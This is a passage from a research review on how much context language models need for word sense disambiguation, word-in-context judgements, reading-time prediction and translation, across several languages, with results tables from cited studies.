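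Comparing accuracy between languages is harder. In *Exploring the Word Sense Disambiguation Capabilities of Large Language Models*, Basile, Siciliani and colleagues (2025) tested open models on five of the languages. BabelNet has no definitions for many senses in some languages, so they ran the test once with only the original definitions and once with machine translations filling the gaps. They also calculated an F1 score that includes words with only one sense. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 with 405 billion parameters.

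| Language | Original definitions | Gaps filled by translation | F1, including words with one sense |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 75.3% | 75.3% | 80.4% |
| German | 79.6% | 66.4% | 83.3% |
| French | 71.5% | 68.0% | 77.6% |
| Spanish | 72.1% | 57.7% | 65.1% |
| Italian | 62.6% | 57.2% | 67.0% |

With the same model, German accuracy is four points above English in the first test and nine points below it in the second. The first German test had only 230 items. Adding missing definitions raised this to 405 and gave the model more senses to choose from on some items. A ranking of languages by accuracy therefore mostly reflects the items and definitions available.

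Every prompt contained a single sentence, so these scores don't show how much context each language needs. The XL-WSD data would make that hard to measure. *Multilingual Substitution-based Word Sense Induction* (2024) excludes eight of the 18 languages because their sets often have only one example per sense, and describes the Bulgarian and Galician examples as short. An experiment in Bulgarian could use all the available context before accuracy levelled off.

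Studies in languages other than English have varied the amount of context, but mostly with people or older programs. Besides the French and Russian studies of short contexts described earlier, Audibert's *Word sense disambiguation criteria* tested 60 French words on about 54,000 labelled occurrences, with windows of up to 10,000 words on each side. The best windows were always one to five words on each side. When the program treated each neighbouring word separately, the best window averaged 1.5 words for nouns, 1.1 for adjectives and 1.8 for verbs. When it used pairs of adjacent words, the averages were 2.4, 2.0 and 2.8.

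These numbers and the useful cues are similar to those in English. French verbs, like English verbs, depended more on their objects than on their subjects, and moving the window one word to the right raised accuracy on verbs by about 0.75%. In Japanese, where the object comes before the verb, a window moved to the left might work better.

Leaving out function words hardly affected accuracy on French nouns but lowered it by 6.9% on verbs. One reason may be that the sense list included idioms. *Mettre sur pied* means to set something up and *mettre à pied* means to suspend an employee, so only the preposition tells them apart. A rule that ignores function words might therefore not carry over from one language or dictionary to another.

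*Beyond Bilingual* (2017) uses translated text to help learn separate vectors for the senses of English words. Widening the context window in the translation improved the results when the second language was Chinese but made them worse when it was French. The researchers suggest setting a separate window for each language.

The experiments described earlier that gave current language models neighbouring sentences all used English words. If a model gained more from those sentences in another language, the reason could be the language itself or the model's weaker knowledge of it. In the idiom study, for example, the language models lost much of their advantage in languages with less text on the web.

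### Two tests of the same word

A test's question format can change the result even when the model, words and senses stay the same. In the word-in-context task (WiC), a model reads two sentences containing the same word and decides whether the word has the same meaning in both, usually without a list of senses. *WiC is Not WSD* (Zhou, Rezaee and colleagues, 2026) compared this task with ordinary sense choice on six open models, using 20 English words with clearly distinct senses. The models explained their reasoning before answering.

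| Task | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Choose the sense of a word in one sentence | 92.7% |
| Choose the sense in each of two sentences, then compare the choices automatically | 89.1% |
| Decide directly whether two uses match, with the senses listed | 84.9% |
| Decide directly whether two uses match, without a list | 78.5% |

Comparing two uses of a word requires choosing a sense for each sentence, so there are two chances to make a mistake, which could account for most of the fall from 92.7% to 89.1%. The further fall when models judge the pair directly comes mainly from small models. The smallest Mistral model scored 82.3% when software compared its two choices and 61.5% when it judged the pair directly. Llama 3 with 70 billion parameters did slightly better when judging directly.

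Without a list, the models also had to guess how fine a distinction the test required. When they had neither a list nor room to reason, they answered "different" for 69.1% of the pairs, although half the pairs had matching senses. In one example, a model separated a sports or social club from a club that makes administrative decisions, but both count as an organised group in the dataset.

On the test with finer WordNet senses, human reviewers checked 140 answers that had been marked wrong and judged 76 to be right. They reviewed only supposed errors, so this does not give the models' true accuracy.

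The two tasks probably need different amounts of context, but Zhou and colleagues did not shorten the sentences, so they did not measure this. A list of senses gives the model extra information. A few nearby words may be enough to choose between two listed senses, but not to decide without a list whether two uses of a word match. An effective context length measured with a list should therefore not be applied to a test without one.

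### Predicting how long people take to read

Researchers who study reading use a model's surprisal to help predict reading times, since people tend to spend longer on words that are harder to predict. Kajikawa, Ai and colleagues (2026), in *Using LMs to Model the Effects of Context and Coreference*, studied how much context GPT-2 needs for this. They used four English collections of reading times, some from eye tracking and others from people who revealed a text word by word.

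The researchers calculated GPT-2's surprisal for each word with 28 context lengths, from 1 to 1,023 tokens. They first predicted reading times from the word's length, position and frequency. Then they added surprisal and measured how much the predictions improved on data not used for fitting.

Longer contexts generally improved the fit, which was best at about 500 to 1,000 tokens. However, after a small peak at two to four tokens, the fit often got worse as the context grew to about 20 tokens. The researchers suggest that reading times reflect both a limited memory for recent words and a longer-lasting record of the people and things in the text.

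To test the second idea, they replaced repeated mentions of the same person or thing in the context with pronouns, such as "he" for "the tall buffalo hunter". At the longest context, this removed 16.5% to 42.4% of the improvement from surprisal, depending on the data. Replacing a similar number of words for things mentioned only once usually removed less of it. Long context therefore seems to help partly because it shows who or what the text is about.

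This experiment measured how well GPT-2 resembles readers, not how much context it uses. Longer context lowered average surprisal for every part of speech, with the largest drop for proper nouns, but the gain in fit to readers for proper nouns was too variable to be reliable. A model can use a lot of context to predict a name while readers spend no more or less time on it.

Proper nouns also behave differently in translation. In the 14-language study, they gained at most 0.021 from context, because the source sentence already contains the name. Researchers therefore have to test each task separately to find out which words need context.

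### Changing the text or the model

The reading-time study also shows why a test of text types needs long passages. Context had little effect in Provo, one of the four collections, but its passages average only 60 tokens. Readers of longer passages from the same sources might have behaved like those in the other collections.

Results for the same models also differed between web text and poems, and between the two test sets for DocHPLT. Discourse dependency is much higher in fiction than in social media posts.

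The general pattern of an effect carries over between models more often than its size does. Kajikawa and colleagues repeated their first experiment on one collection of stories with GPT-Neo, GPT-J and OPT models of up to 66 billion parameters, and the curves had the same general shape as GPT-2's. But an earlier finding that the smallest GPT-2 predicts reading times best did not hold on their newest dataset, where the next larger GPT-2 did better.

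Context helped some translation systems much more than others. In the 14-language study, it raised pronoun F1 from 0.613 to 0.614 for the small German system and from 0.633 to 0.635 for a larger system pretrained on web text, while DeepL gained almost 0.1. The researchers warn that their results may not apply to newer systems, especially large language models trained on long texts. Unrelated text also harms some models far more than others, as Mohammed and Niculae found when they gave models random tokens.

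### Which findings carry over

True context usually helps a system that has learned to handle it, including for pronouns in several languages. Exceptions, such as politeness in DeepL's Chinese, are common enough that researchers should check for the effect in each new language.

Diminishing returns from added context are also widespread. The first sentence of context added the most to CXMI for German, French and Japanese. Reading times are a partial exception because of the dip below 20 tokens.

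The word classes that need the most context differ less between languages than between tasks. Pronouns usually need more context than nouns in translation, whereas names benefit most from context in next-word prediction. Even within translation, if a language drops its pronouns, the verb can need that context instead.

No fixed number of words or sentences has carried over across languages and tasks. A French program for choosing word senses did best with one or two words on each side, while predictions of English reading times were best with about 500 to 1,000 tokens. In software documentation, the passage that explained "posting periods" was ten paragraphs away. For a new language or task, the safest approach is to measure performance again at a range of context lengths, with a random-context control at each length.
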